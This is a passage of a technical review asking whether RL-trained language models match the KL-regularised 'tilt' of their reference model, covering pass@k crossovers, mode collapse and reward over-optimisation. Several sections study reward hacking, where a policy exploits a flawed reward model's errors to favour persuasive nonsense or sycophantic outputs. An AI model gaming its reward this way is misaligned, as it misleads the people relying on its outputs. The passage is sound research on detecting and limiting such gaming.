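The three training methods fell below the curve for partly different reasons. DPO never uses the reward model, only the preference data behind it, so it may reach a tilt by a somewhat different reward. GRPO's rescaling makes the tilt stronger on some prompts than on others, so even a perfectly trained GRPO policy would fall below a curve with one shared β. Neither explanation applies to PPO if it optimises the stated objective, so its shortfall is the clearest evidence that training failed to reach the tilt.

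*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* calls the shortfall a structural limitation of these methods. That may be too strong, since the paper also cites work in which calibrating the rewards closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

### An exact tilt also exploits the reward model's errors

A reward model is a proxy for what people want. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising during optimisation, while the "gold" score from the 6-billion-parameter judge rose at first and later fell. The gold score followed d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b log d) for PPO, where d is the square root of drift and the constants a and b differ between the methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the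 measure of quality.

Such a decline does not prove that training has gone beyond conditioning the reference model on good answers. The claim being tested concerns the reward used in training, including its errors, and an exact tilt by a flawed reward can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose a reference model gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, with proxy and true rewards of 0, and a good answer 10% of the time, with both rewards equal to 1. The remaining 0.1% of answers are persuasive nonsense, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1. The table shows the effect of the exact tilt by the proxy reward.

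| β | Drift (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 2.66 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 4.17 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

As β decreases, the tilt at first mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, but below about 0.2, most answers are nonsense. A training failure can't be the cause, because no training was involved.

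Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and exponential tilts, the mean true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how true reward varies with the proxy score. The theorem therefore allows steady improvement, although they describe reward hacking as inevitable for such methods.

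Random errors in the proxy need not make the true reward decline. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, tilting by the proxy raises the true reward by a fixed share of the proxy gain, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. Gao and colleagues infer from the fall in their gold scores that the errors had some other form, and they mainly suspect that the errors arose on outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

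Very heavy-tailed errors are worse because a policy can exploit them with little drift. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty gives no protection in this case. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², a policy that gives 1% of its probability to outputs with errors above 10,000 gains about 200 in proxy reward for a drift of 0.13 nats. Giving 0.1% to outputs with errors above a million gains about 2,000 for 0.02 nats. The average of exp(r/β) is infinite for such a reward, so the objective has no optimum and the tilted distribution in the claim does not exist.

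*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training produces the exact tilt and studies how to repair the reward beforehand. In the paper's simplest setting, the reference model produces bad outputs with a small total probability ε, and an automated judge mistakenly scores each of them γ higher than a good output. The judge looks accurate on typical samples because it is wrong on only a fraction ε of them. The tilt multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/β). With ε = 0.1% and γ = 1, bad outputs make up 0.3% of the tilted distribution at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1.

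Expert labels on ordinary samples rarely reveal such errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead collect expert labels on samples from an "envelope" distribution, which covers the outputs that would become common under any reward close to the judge's. When there are many different bad outputs, finding them with ordinary samples takes on the order of 1/ε times as many labels as with envelope samples. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with reference samples did not. A method derived from the tilt can therefore help in practice, even though trained models often fall short of the tilt's reward.

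The comparison between PPO and best-of-n supports the same reading of over-optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score rather than against drift, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Quality also fell under best-of-n, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the flawed reward is enough to cause a decline. Over-optimisation would count against the claim only if a trained model's true quality differed from that of the exact tilt by the same proxy at the same drift.

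## Does training shift the odds of success equally on every prompt?

With a pass/fail reward, an exact tilt raises the log-odds of success by 1/β on every prompt. If that shift is 1.8, the odds rise about sixfold, so a success rate of 1% becomes 6%, 10% becomes 40% and 50% becomes 86%. The most detailed test of this prediction so far, on an image generator, found very unequal shifts. Several studies of language models found that training lowers the odds of success on some prompts, which is a worse problem for the claim.

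### An exact tilt never lowers success

The shift 1/β is always positive, so success rises on every prompt where the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. This holds even if β differs between prompts. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the size of the shift but not its sign.

The chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which increases with p. If training lowers p on no prompt, the trained model's pass@k is at least the reference model's at every k, so their pass@k curves never cross. With a shift of 1.8, a prompt that starts at 1% has a pass@64 of 47% before training and 98% after. The curves meet at very large k because both models eventually solve everything the reference model can solve.

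Reweighting by correctness alone can't produce a crossover, where the reference model overtakes the trained one at large k, so a real crossover refutes the exact tilt by correctness. People often cite crossovers as evidence that reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model can already do. That may be true in a loose sense, but the reweighting would have to depend on something besides correctness.

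The argument assumes that the reward measures only correctness, since a tilt by a reward with a format or length bonus can lower correctness. It also assumes sampling from the models' full distributions, but the language-model studies below mostly sampled at temperature 0.6. If temperature acted on whole outputs, the argument would still hold, because raising a tilt and its reference to the same power gives another tilt. But temperature acts on one token at a time. An exact tilt may favour an opening that leads to many different correct answers and one common wrong answer, and low-temperature sampling may then pick the wrong one. So a small crossover at temperature 0.6 is strong evidence against the tilt, but not quite proof.

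### An image generator gains most on positions

Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with a public checkpoint trained from it by Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for models that turn noise into an image step by step. The training used a small KL penalty and a reward from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image has the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in the prompt.

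The 398 test prompts follow GenEval's templates, but none were used to train the checkpoint. Each model generated 32 images per prompt from the same starting noises. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges, a detector and a vision-language model, both passed it.

For each prompt, Bhatnagar computed the change in log-odds, adding 0.5 to each count so that a prompt with no successes didn't give an infinite value. The weighted average was 1.80, with a 95% interval from 1.60 to 1.99. The table compares the data with what we would expect if the shift were the same for every prompt.

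| Quantity | Under one common shift | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| I², the share of variation between prompts that sampling noise does not explain | 0 | 0.69 |
| Slope of the shift against the base model's log-odds | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Base images that match one trained image, with perfect selection | 4.5 | 7.2 |

The slope of −0.06 comes from simulating an exact tilt and analysing it the same way. The steeper observed slope means prompts that are hard for the base model gained more than a common shift would produce.

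The accuracy gap is the weakest of these results. Simulated tilts also exceed the accuracy predicted from their own estimated shift, by 1.7 points on average, compared with 6.5 points here. Fitting the shift by maximum likelihood instead gives 2.35, which reproduces the 68.0% by construction, but no choice of shift removes the spread between prompts.

GRPO's rescaling doesn't explain the spread either. Bhatnagar fitted the formula for the success rate that exact GRPO settles at with a pass/fail reward. The formula predicted an accuracy of 49.9% and fit worse than the common shift, with a log-likelihood of −7,700 against −5,826.

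Much of the spread follows the type of prompt. The last column of the table below gives the factor by which the overall odds rose. The base model's figures use a slightly different sampling setting from the shift test, but this made little difference to the main results.

| What the prompt asks for | Prompts | Base model | Trained model | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of object, each with a count | 60 | 9.9% | 16.1% | 1.7 |
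| Three objects, each with a colour | 60 | 15.1% | 46.0% | 4.8 |
| Colours and a position | 60 | 14.2% | 73.4% | 17 |
| A position, with objects the reward can't recognise | 19 | 22.0% | 92.4% | 43 |

Pooling prompts of unequal difficulty shrinks an odds ratio, so a sixfold rise in the odds on every prompt could not produce the results in the last two rows. Errors by the automatic judges don't explain those results either. People also judged one image per prompt from each model. On the 79 position prompts, 26.6% of the base model's images were correct, compared with 92.4% of the trained model's. On the other 319 prompts, the figures were 65.8% and 75.9%.

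The base model usually draws the requested objects in the wrong layout. In a separate experiment on 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar used the trained model for the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model for the rest. This kept 89% of the gain, so training mostly changed the early steps, which set the coarse arrangement.

### Prompts that only the trained model solved

In up to 128 tries per prompt, both models solved 362 of the 398 prompts and neither solved 13. The trained model alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3, or 5 after the labellers agreed on rules for disputed images. Of the 20 prompts that only the trained model solved, 13 specify an object's position. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of the 20. Most of the other 10 combine a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza.

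These 20 prompts are weaker evidence against the tilt than the spread in shifts is. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. A sixfold rise in the odds would take that to 1.7%, enough to solve the prompt within 128 tries about nine times in ten. Bhatnagar also hand-checked only the base images that the judges had passed, so the base model may have solved more.

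The exact claim doesn't cover a second checkpoint, which the Flow-GRPO developers trained without a KL penalty. A single image from this checkpoint was correct for 58.1% of the prompts, against 68.5% for the main checkpoint on the same 16 starting noises. It kept most of the gain on position prompts (73.7% against 78.2%) but fell further behind the main checkpoint on the others (54.2% against 66.1%). Without the penalty, the model was free to move further from the base model, but it didn't become stronger where the base model is weak. The two runs may differ in other ways, such as length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

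### How much the image result refutes

Bhatnagar gives three reasons to treat the tilt as a reference point and not to estimate β from the shift. Training applied the KL term at each denoising step rather than to the distribution of final images. The reward was a graded GenEval score, whereas in the test images are classified only as right or wrong. Training also stopped before reaching the optimum.

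The first two could produce unequal shifts even with a perfect optimiser. The model can't choose its starting noise, so with a penalty on the steps, the optimal policy tilts the base model's distribution separately for each starting noise. Averaging over noises then reduces the shift by an amount that differs between prompts. A graded reward adds to the unevenness because it also raises the probability of partly right images. The result therefore rules out the same shift in the odds of success on every prompt for this checkpoint, but it doesn't rule out an exact tilt by the actual training reward, which could also shift those odds unequally.

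Testing on new prompts adds another gap, because the objective covers only the prompts used in training, and the model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how the network generalises. This gap also affects most of the language-model results.

### Base models overtake at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) made pass@k crossovers the central evidence in the debate about what RLVR does. It compared each trained model with the model it was trained from, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

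Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid argument.

The exact claim does not cover many of these runs, because they had no KL penalty. These include the DAPO and Oat-Zero checkpoints and the six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, that Yue and colleagues ran themselves for a controlled comparison. For their main set of mathematics checkpoints, from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, they report the algorithm, data and correctness-only reward but do not state a KL penalty weight.

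The claim does cover one run, in which Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 to GRPO. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. If training reached its optimum, the penalty should have kept the model able to solve every prompt the base model could solve. The result is in the opposite direction from what the tilt implies, though it comes from a single run.

The runs without a penalty had accuracy as their only objective. In the controlled comparison, their accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to just 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They were still far from the optimum of that objective, and poor generalisation can't explain the shortfall because accuracy was measured on the problems used for training.

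### Few published crossovers survive a paired test

When the pass@k curves of the base and trained models cross, the crossing may be noise. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so an error that pushes the difference between the models below zero at one k tends to do the same at the next. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, computes this difference on the same prompts and puts a confidence band around the whole difference curve. A crossover counts only if the band shows the trained model ahead at some k and behind at a larger one.

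Only one of nine public checkpoints showed a crossover by this standard, and it did not hold after correction for multiple tests. The tests limited answers to between roughly 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. All four SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints that Yue and colleagues had used showed a visible crossover, but three of those crossovers failed the test.

The token limit matters because base models often ramble, and an answer that gets cut off counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the base model's answers hit the limit, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, a model trained from it. There was no crossover at 8,000 tokens. One appeared at 16,000 but was not statistically significant, and at 32,000 it was significant.

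Yang then tested four models at the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 samples per problem. The changes are in percentage points.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

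Both supported crossovers begin between about 11 and 63 samples. Crossovers do happen, but they are smaller and less common than they appeared in the early plots.

Yang's comparison of public checkpoints doesn't separate those trained with a KL penalty from those trained without one. Yang's controlled runs avoid this problem because all four GRPO models were trained with the penalty. The runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and also included one model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Yang measured all five models on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples for each hard one.

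| Training | KL weight | First k behind the base model | Change at k = 4,096 (points) | p-value for any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.001 | 214 | −0.33 | 0.043 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.001 | 178 | −0.57 | 0.008 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 0.001 | 234 | −0.53 | 0.045 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 0.0001 | 216 | −0.47 | 0.075 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | Never | +0.80 | 1.00 |

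Only the run with groups of 8 has a crossover that the confidence band supports, and its p-value stays below 0.05 after multiplying by four to correct for testing four runs. The loss is small, 17 problems in 3,000, compared with a gain of about 23 points at k = 1. But a tilt allows no loss, so this run is the clearest refutation of the weak claim by this method.

The strong claim fails by a much wider margin. At β = 0.001, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by e^1000, which would make the first answer correct on nearly every problem the base model can solve. But the GRPO models still gave about four different final answers per problem on average.

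### Problems with equal success rates end up far apart

If training shifted the odds of success equally on every prompt, any two prompts with the same starting success rate would end with the same rate. Yang found two problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, that the base model each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

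Two extreme cases among 1,060 problems could be luck, so Yang split the trained model's samples into two halves. If one curve relates the starting rate to the final rate, a problem's deviation from the curve in one half should be uncorrelated with its deviation in the other. For ProRL, the correlation was 0.89. The test rejected a single curve in all 20 datasets, including those from the GRPO runs with a known penalty. This counts against any rule that depends only on the starting success rate, including a common shift in the odds.

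A fitted average over problems looks much more orderly. If training shifts every prompt's log-odds equally, plotting the trained model's log-odds against the base model's gives a slope of 1. Yang found slopes of 0.84 for ProRL and 0.96 for DeepScaleR once the fit allowed for the spread. Bhatnagar's slope of −0.23 for the shift corresponds to 0.77 on this scale. In both studies, hard prompts gained somewhat more on average, but the variation among prompts of equal difficulty is a bigger departure from the tilt.

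Yang suggests an explanation that changes the tilt only slightly. Suppose the optimal policy multiplies exp(r/β) by the reference distribution raised to a power α above 1, as in power sampling. The log-odds of success then become α times their old value, plus 1/β, plus a term h that depends on how concentrated the correct and incorrect answers are.

Two prompts might each have one correct output with probability 10%. The first has a single wrong output with probability 90%, while the second has 90 wrong outputs with probability 1% each. With α = 2 and no reward for correctness, success falls to 1.2% on the first prompt and rises to 53% on the second.

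This could account for much of what Yang saw, but the standard objective has α = 1, which makes h zero for every prompt, so the odds of success shift equally on all of them. If training behaves as though α were above 1, something other than the stated reward and penalty is sharpening the model.

### What happens on the problems that lose

In Yang's 32,000-token test, DeepScaleR never solved 33 problems that the base model solved at least once, and it solved 12 that the base model never did, for a net loss of 21 problems at k = 128. Yang reports that removing the 33 "locked" problems eliminates the crossover. At k = 128 this has to happen, because only the gains remain, so it doesn't show that these problems are special. Some of them are also bound to be due to chance, since the base model may have solved them with a single lucky sample.

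The individual answers are better evidence. On these problems, the trained models gave the same wrong answer 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 32% on comparable problems that they still solved. In a deeper check on an earlier set of 22 such problems, ProRL failed 13 of them in all 4,352 attempts.

Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model and had it continue. ProRL never reached the right answer from the first 128 tokens, and reached it 17% of the time from the first 4,096. One continuation referred to the step that the correct answer depends on, cast doubt on it, and returned to the usual wrong answer. An exact tilt also applies after any opening, so it finishes correctly at least as often as the base model does from the same opening. Near the end of a correct solution, the base model would probably do considerably better than 17%.

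*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) looked for losses among "boundary" prompts, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has at least a 40% chance of solving in 256 attempts (pass@256). Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems using GRPO without a KL penalty, with three random seeds. Accuracy on the test set rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. All three seeds ended below the base model on pass@256, but the drop is about as large as the variation between seeds.

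On a separate set of 3,000 prompts, pass@256 on boundary prompts fell by 39 points, and the trained model no longer solved an average of 654 boundary prompts that the base model had solved. The exact count is uncertain, because another of Zhou's tables lists only 201 lost prompts across all difficulty levels.

Zhou notes that the exact KL-regularised optimum would raise success on these prompts, and attributes the loss to small training groups that seldom include the rare correct answers. In one control run with a KL weight of 0.035, overall pass@256 was 70.3%, above the base model's, but pass@256 on boundary prompts fell by 18 points. So a trained model can violate the tilt on a whole class of prompts even without an overall crossover.

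Yue and colleagues found that a penalty made matters worse, while Zhou found that one 35 times as strong helped. Each result comes from one run.

### A tilt over strategies can produce a crossover

In the derivation of the tilt, each prompt has its own distribution, which training can adjust without affecting the others. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) studies the opposite extreme, where the model uses one mix of solution strategies on all prompts.

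Let w_j be the probability of choosing strategy j, and f_j the share of all prompts' attempts that the strategy gets right on average. Training then gives

w_j (after) ∝ w_j (before) · exp(τ f_j)

where τ measures the amount of training. This is also the exact optimum of the usual objective, with τ = 1/β, if the model must use the same mix everywhere and the penalty applies to the mix. It is an exponential tilt, but each strategy's reward is its average success over all prompts, so a strategy that is vital for a few prompts can lose out.

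For example, suppose strategy A can solve only nine of every ten prompts, and strategy B only the tenth. Each succeeds half the time on the prompts it can solve. The model starts by choosing A with probability 70%, and training with τ = 5 raises this to 94.5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each of the nine prompts | 35% | 47% |
| Success on the tenth prompt | 15% | 2.7% |
| Pass@1 | 33% | 43% |
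| Pass@16 | 99% | 94% |

The curves cross at k = 7 even though the optimisation is perfect. The same mechanism would lead to different success rates after training for two prompts that start with equal rates but depend on different strategies, as may be the case for Yang's two AIME problems.

Liu proves that every gain in pass@1 must lower success on some prompt if each strategy is the only one that solves some set of prompts. Being the best on some prompts isn't enough, because a strategy that does well across all prompts can replace the others without lowering success on any prompt. The exact condition is that the prompts can be given positive weights that make every strategy's weighted success equal. A crossover in pass@k needs more, and is certain if the hardest prompts are solved only by strategies whose average success is below the model's initial pass@1, as in the example.

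Liu also proves that no crossover occurs if each prompt has a separate policy and training follows the exact gradient. A crossover in this setting therefore requires a policy shared between prompts or error from small samples.

The theorem alone can't settle whether RLVR adds reasoning ability, though Liu presents it as doing so. It assumes one fixed mix of strategies, which is much too strong because language models can choose a strategy to suit the prompt. Nobody has shown that real strategies are as exclusive as the theorem requires, either. Liu trained no model, and the empirical support is a rereading of Zhou's published curves, which show a loss of 0.8 points at the largest k and come from runs with no KL penalty. A direct test would be to identify strategies in the reference model's answers and check whether prompts that depend on the same strategy gain or lose together.

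## Do equally rewarded outputs keep their original proportions?

People most often cite loss of diversity as evidence against the claim. After reinforcement learning, language models tend to repeat the same phrasings and solutions, a pattern known as mode collapse. But an exact tilt can also greatly reduce diversity. Suppose a reference model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over 60 wrong answers. Two of its samples differ about 83% of the time. If we filter the model to keep only correct answers, two samples never differ. A fall in diversity therefore counts against the claim only if some outputs became less likely relative to others with the same reward.

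### Small reward gaps can leave a single output

A learned reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000. If the reward model was trained on pairs, a gap of 0.1 means that annotators choose the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. If the base model gives both answers the same probability, the exact optimum chooses the higher-scoring one more than 99.99% of the time.

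GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimal policy under the usual objective is therefore collapsed. At β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, the same gap multiplies the ratio by more than 10^43. They checked the theory by training a simple distribution over 100 tokens, with no neural network. One group of tokens had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicts that the preference between the groups flips at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

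GX-Chen and colleagues define collapse more broadly than is needed here. They call a policy diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. If two correct answers with equal reward start at 99 to 1 in the base model, an exact tilt keeps that ratio. They count this as a failure of the objective, but it is what should happen if RLHF policies equal reward-conditioned sampling.

Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward of the rarer outputs among those that score above a threshold. The bonus is β times the log of how many times rarer an output is than a chosen common one from the same group. In the earlier four-output example with β = 1, a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, would make output 3 as likely as output 2.

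Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, reach a similar diagnosis out of concern for minority opinions. They want a model to give each answer as often as annotators prefer it, which requires probabilities proportional to exp(r). The RLHF optimum has an extra factor of π_0 and divides r by β. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and A is three times as likely as B under the reference model. The optimal policy then gives A 82% of the time at β = 1 and 99.4% at β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy (the spread of the policy's probabilities), which makes the optimum match the 60–40 split. They are criticising the RLHF optimum itself, so their argument is not evidence that training fails to reach it.

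An entropy bonus also changes the predicted ratio between equally rewarded outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for an objective with a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight η. At that optimum, two equally rewarded outputs that started at a ratio of k have a ratio of k^(β/(β+η)). If β and η are equal, a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. So if a run with an entropy bonus leaves the proportions unchanged, it has not reached its optimum.

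With graded rewards, even the size of the diversity loss can be unclear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, with a learned reward model and sampled ten answers to each test prompt. GRPO raised a measure of variety in wording from 0.413 to 0.497 but lowered a measure of variety in meaning from 0.220 to 0.193. The average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. These figures don't test the claim, because the answers had different rewards.

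### Collapse blamed on the wrong training method

In November 2022, a researcher writing as Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a well-known early post about collapse in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Asked for a random number, the model favoured a few numbers much more strongly than the base model did. It also gave nearly the same answer to some open questions every time. Janus attributed this to RLHF, but it turned out that the model had not been trained with RLHF.

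Janus corrected the post after it emerged that OpenAI had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had given the top rating. The behaviour was real, but it was not evidence about the optimum of the RLHF objective. If the training data had consisted only of top-rated samples from the model's own starting point, perfect fine-tuning would have reproduced the starting model's distribution filtered to top-rated outputs, which is closer to literal conditioning than RLHF is.

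### A test with two correct answers

Pass/fail rewards remove most of the ambiguity, because all correct outputs receive the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and rewarded either answer if it was properly formatted. They trained it with a range of KL weights and random seeds. Most runs learned the format, but all except one collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured.

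GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but the theory predicts that when rewards are tied, the ratio of 1s to 2s among properly formatted answers stays where it started, whatever the value of β. They don't state the starting ratio in their account of the experiment, so the runs that ended on 1 might have inherited an extreme preference. But an exact tilt never reverses the order of two tied outputs, so at least the runs that ended on 2 departed from it.

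The exact optimum of the modified reward gives both numbers equal probability. Many runs came close to this, but some did not, so training sometimes missed a target designed to be diverse.

### Is the target or the divergence to blame?

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) disagree with GX-Chen and colleagues about the cause. They consider the filtered model a good target and blame the divergence that reinforcement learning minimises, KL(π‖π*), which stays small even when a policy drops some of the target's outputs.

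The choice of divergence can't matter at the exact optimum, since KL(π‖π*) and KL(π*‖π) are both zero only when the policy equals the tilted target π*. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point about flexible models. The choice matters if the network can't represent the target or training stops short of it. So if the divergence is responsible for lost diversity, the trained policy doesn't equal the tilted target.

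Kruszewski and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each proof. They trained on about 10,000 problems and held out 200. Their method uses a family of divergences between the two KL directions, always with the filtered model as the target. Models trained near KL(π‖π*) were more likely to prove a theorem in one attempt, while those trained near KL(π*‖π) proved more theorems given 256 attempts. Because these models differ, at least some missed the target, although poor generalisation to the held-out problems could explain part of the difference.

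Kruszewski and colleagues' evidence on GRPO is more dramatic but weaker. On one problem, all 16 GRPO samples were the same proof. For that to happen even half the time, a single proof needs about 96% of the probability. But they ran GRPO without a KL penalty by default, and without one any mix of correct proofs is optimal. A version with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 lost much less coverage. More accurate models also tended to use a narrower range of lemmas, but this comparison included failed proofs, so removing wrong answers could explain some of the narrowing.

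Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame the direction of the divergence. They write that GRPO's KL penalty doesn't help, because the policy still collapses within the high-reward region. When rewards are tied, this collapse must be a failure to reach the optimum, since the penalty fixes the proportions at the optimum. Their method samples a group of outputs and pushes the policy's relative preferences within the group towards weights proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α is a temperature.

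They tested it on hard optimisation problems such as finding short routes. The method's solutions scored 43.9% for closeness to the best known solution, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On image versions of the problems, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. These scores measure solution quality, not the proportions of equally rewarded outputs. The weights exp(r/α) also leave out the reference model, so they favour equal shares for tied outputs. The results show that a different target can be useful, but not how far GRPO was from its own target.

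*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to reward maximisation and says the KL penalty counteracts it but needs careful tuning. That is right for outcomes of similar but unequal quality, where a small β leaves little probability on any but the best. When outcomes have exactly equal rewards, the optimal policy preserves their reference proportions for any positive β, so no tuning is needed. If those proportions changed with β in practice, that would suggest the training procedure was responsible.

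### Strategy collapse in mathematics

Complete solutions rarely repeat word for word, so a test on long answers has to group them. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) groups solutions by their effect on one another during training. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if reinforcing one makes the other more likely and both respond alike to training on other solutions. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups matched recognisable methods. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods.

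Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate nearly all of the policy's probability on one strategy when run without a KL penalty. The theorem assumes that learning rates and answer lengths fall within a particular range and that accuracy has not yet broken down. Because it covers only training without the penalty, the concentration alone does not refute the claim.

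According to another of their theorems, a KL penalty can't prevent concentration if the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β. For example, a strategy that starts at 25% reaches 99% if it leads every other strategy by 5.7β, which is less than 0.006 when β = 0.001. The theorem predicts no concentration when there is no lead, which agrees with the rule for ties.

The result depends heavily on how a strategy's reward is defined. Suppose one method succeeds 60% of the time and another 30%. The filtered model keeps the correct solutions from each, so it only doubles the first method's share relative to the second. If the model instead reweighted whole methods by their average success, it would multiply this ratio by e^300 at β = 0.001. Such a model would be an exact tilt over strategies but not over outputs, much like the shared mix of strategies in Liu's analysis of success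 rates.

In their experiments, accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition eventually dropped sharply under GRPO and four variants, including one with a KL penalty. The model also became less able to use different methods when prompted to. An exact tilt by correctness can't lower accuracy on the problems it covers, so the drop suggests a failure of training or of generalisation to new problems.

Their remedy happens to enforce the rule for ties by averaging the log-ratio over the correct solutions from each strategy and penalising differences between these averages. Under an exact tilt by correctness, every correct solution to a problem has the same log-ratio, so the penalty would be zero and have no effect, but in practice it helped. The table compares GRPO with and without the penalty, using prompts that suggest four methods in both cases.

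| Starting model | Test | GRPO with suggested methods | With the penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 81.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2026 | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 69.6% | 73.4% |

The MATH-500 gains are more reliable than the AIME figures, which come from only 30 problems with four attempts each. The MATH-500 gains suggest that ordinary GRPO increases the probability of some correct methods faster than others. This evidence is indirect, since accuracy can improve for other reasons and Huang and colleagues do not report the log-ratios.

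### Self-distillation has a different optimum

Some training methods reduce diversity among correct answers even when they work perfectly. In self-distillation, for example, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a correct solution to the problem, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without access to the solution.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the optimum for a version with a KL penalty. They assume that the teacher is the fixed reference model with a correct solution c added to its prompt. The optimum is then

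π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp( E_c[ log( π_0(y | c) / π_0(y) ) ] / (1 + β) )

This is a tilt in which the reward is how much more likely y becomes, on average, after the model is shown a correct solution. Two correct answers can therefore get different rewards. A standard solution gains more than an unusual one because it resembles most demonstrations. Suppose the standard solution starts out twice as likely, and a demonstration raises its log-probability by one nat more than the unusual solution's. The ratio of their probabilities rises from 2 to 5.4 if β = 0, and to 3.3 if β = 1. An ordinary tilt by correctness would leave the ratio at 2.

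One simulation compared GRPO with self-distillation in a space of 100 actions, where two separate regions earned the same reward. GRPO kept both regions at every positive β tested. Self-distillation collapsed to the region that the starting policy slightly favoured, whatever the value of β. So GRPO doesn't inevitably lose equally rewarded outputs. The simulated policy, however, was a simple distribution over actions, not a large network writing thousands of tokens.

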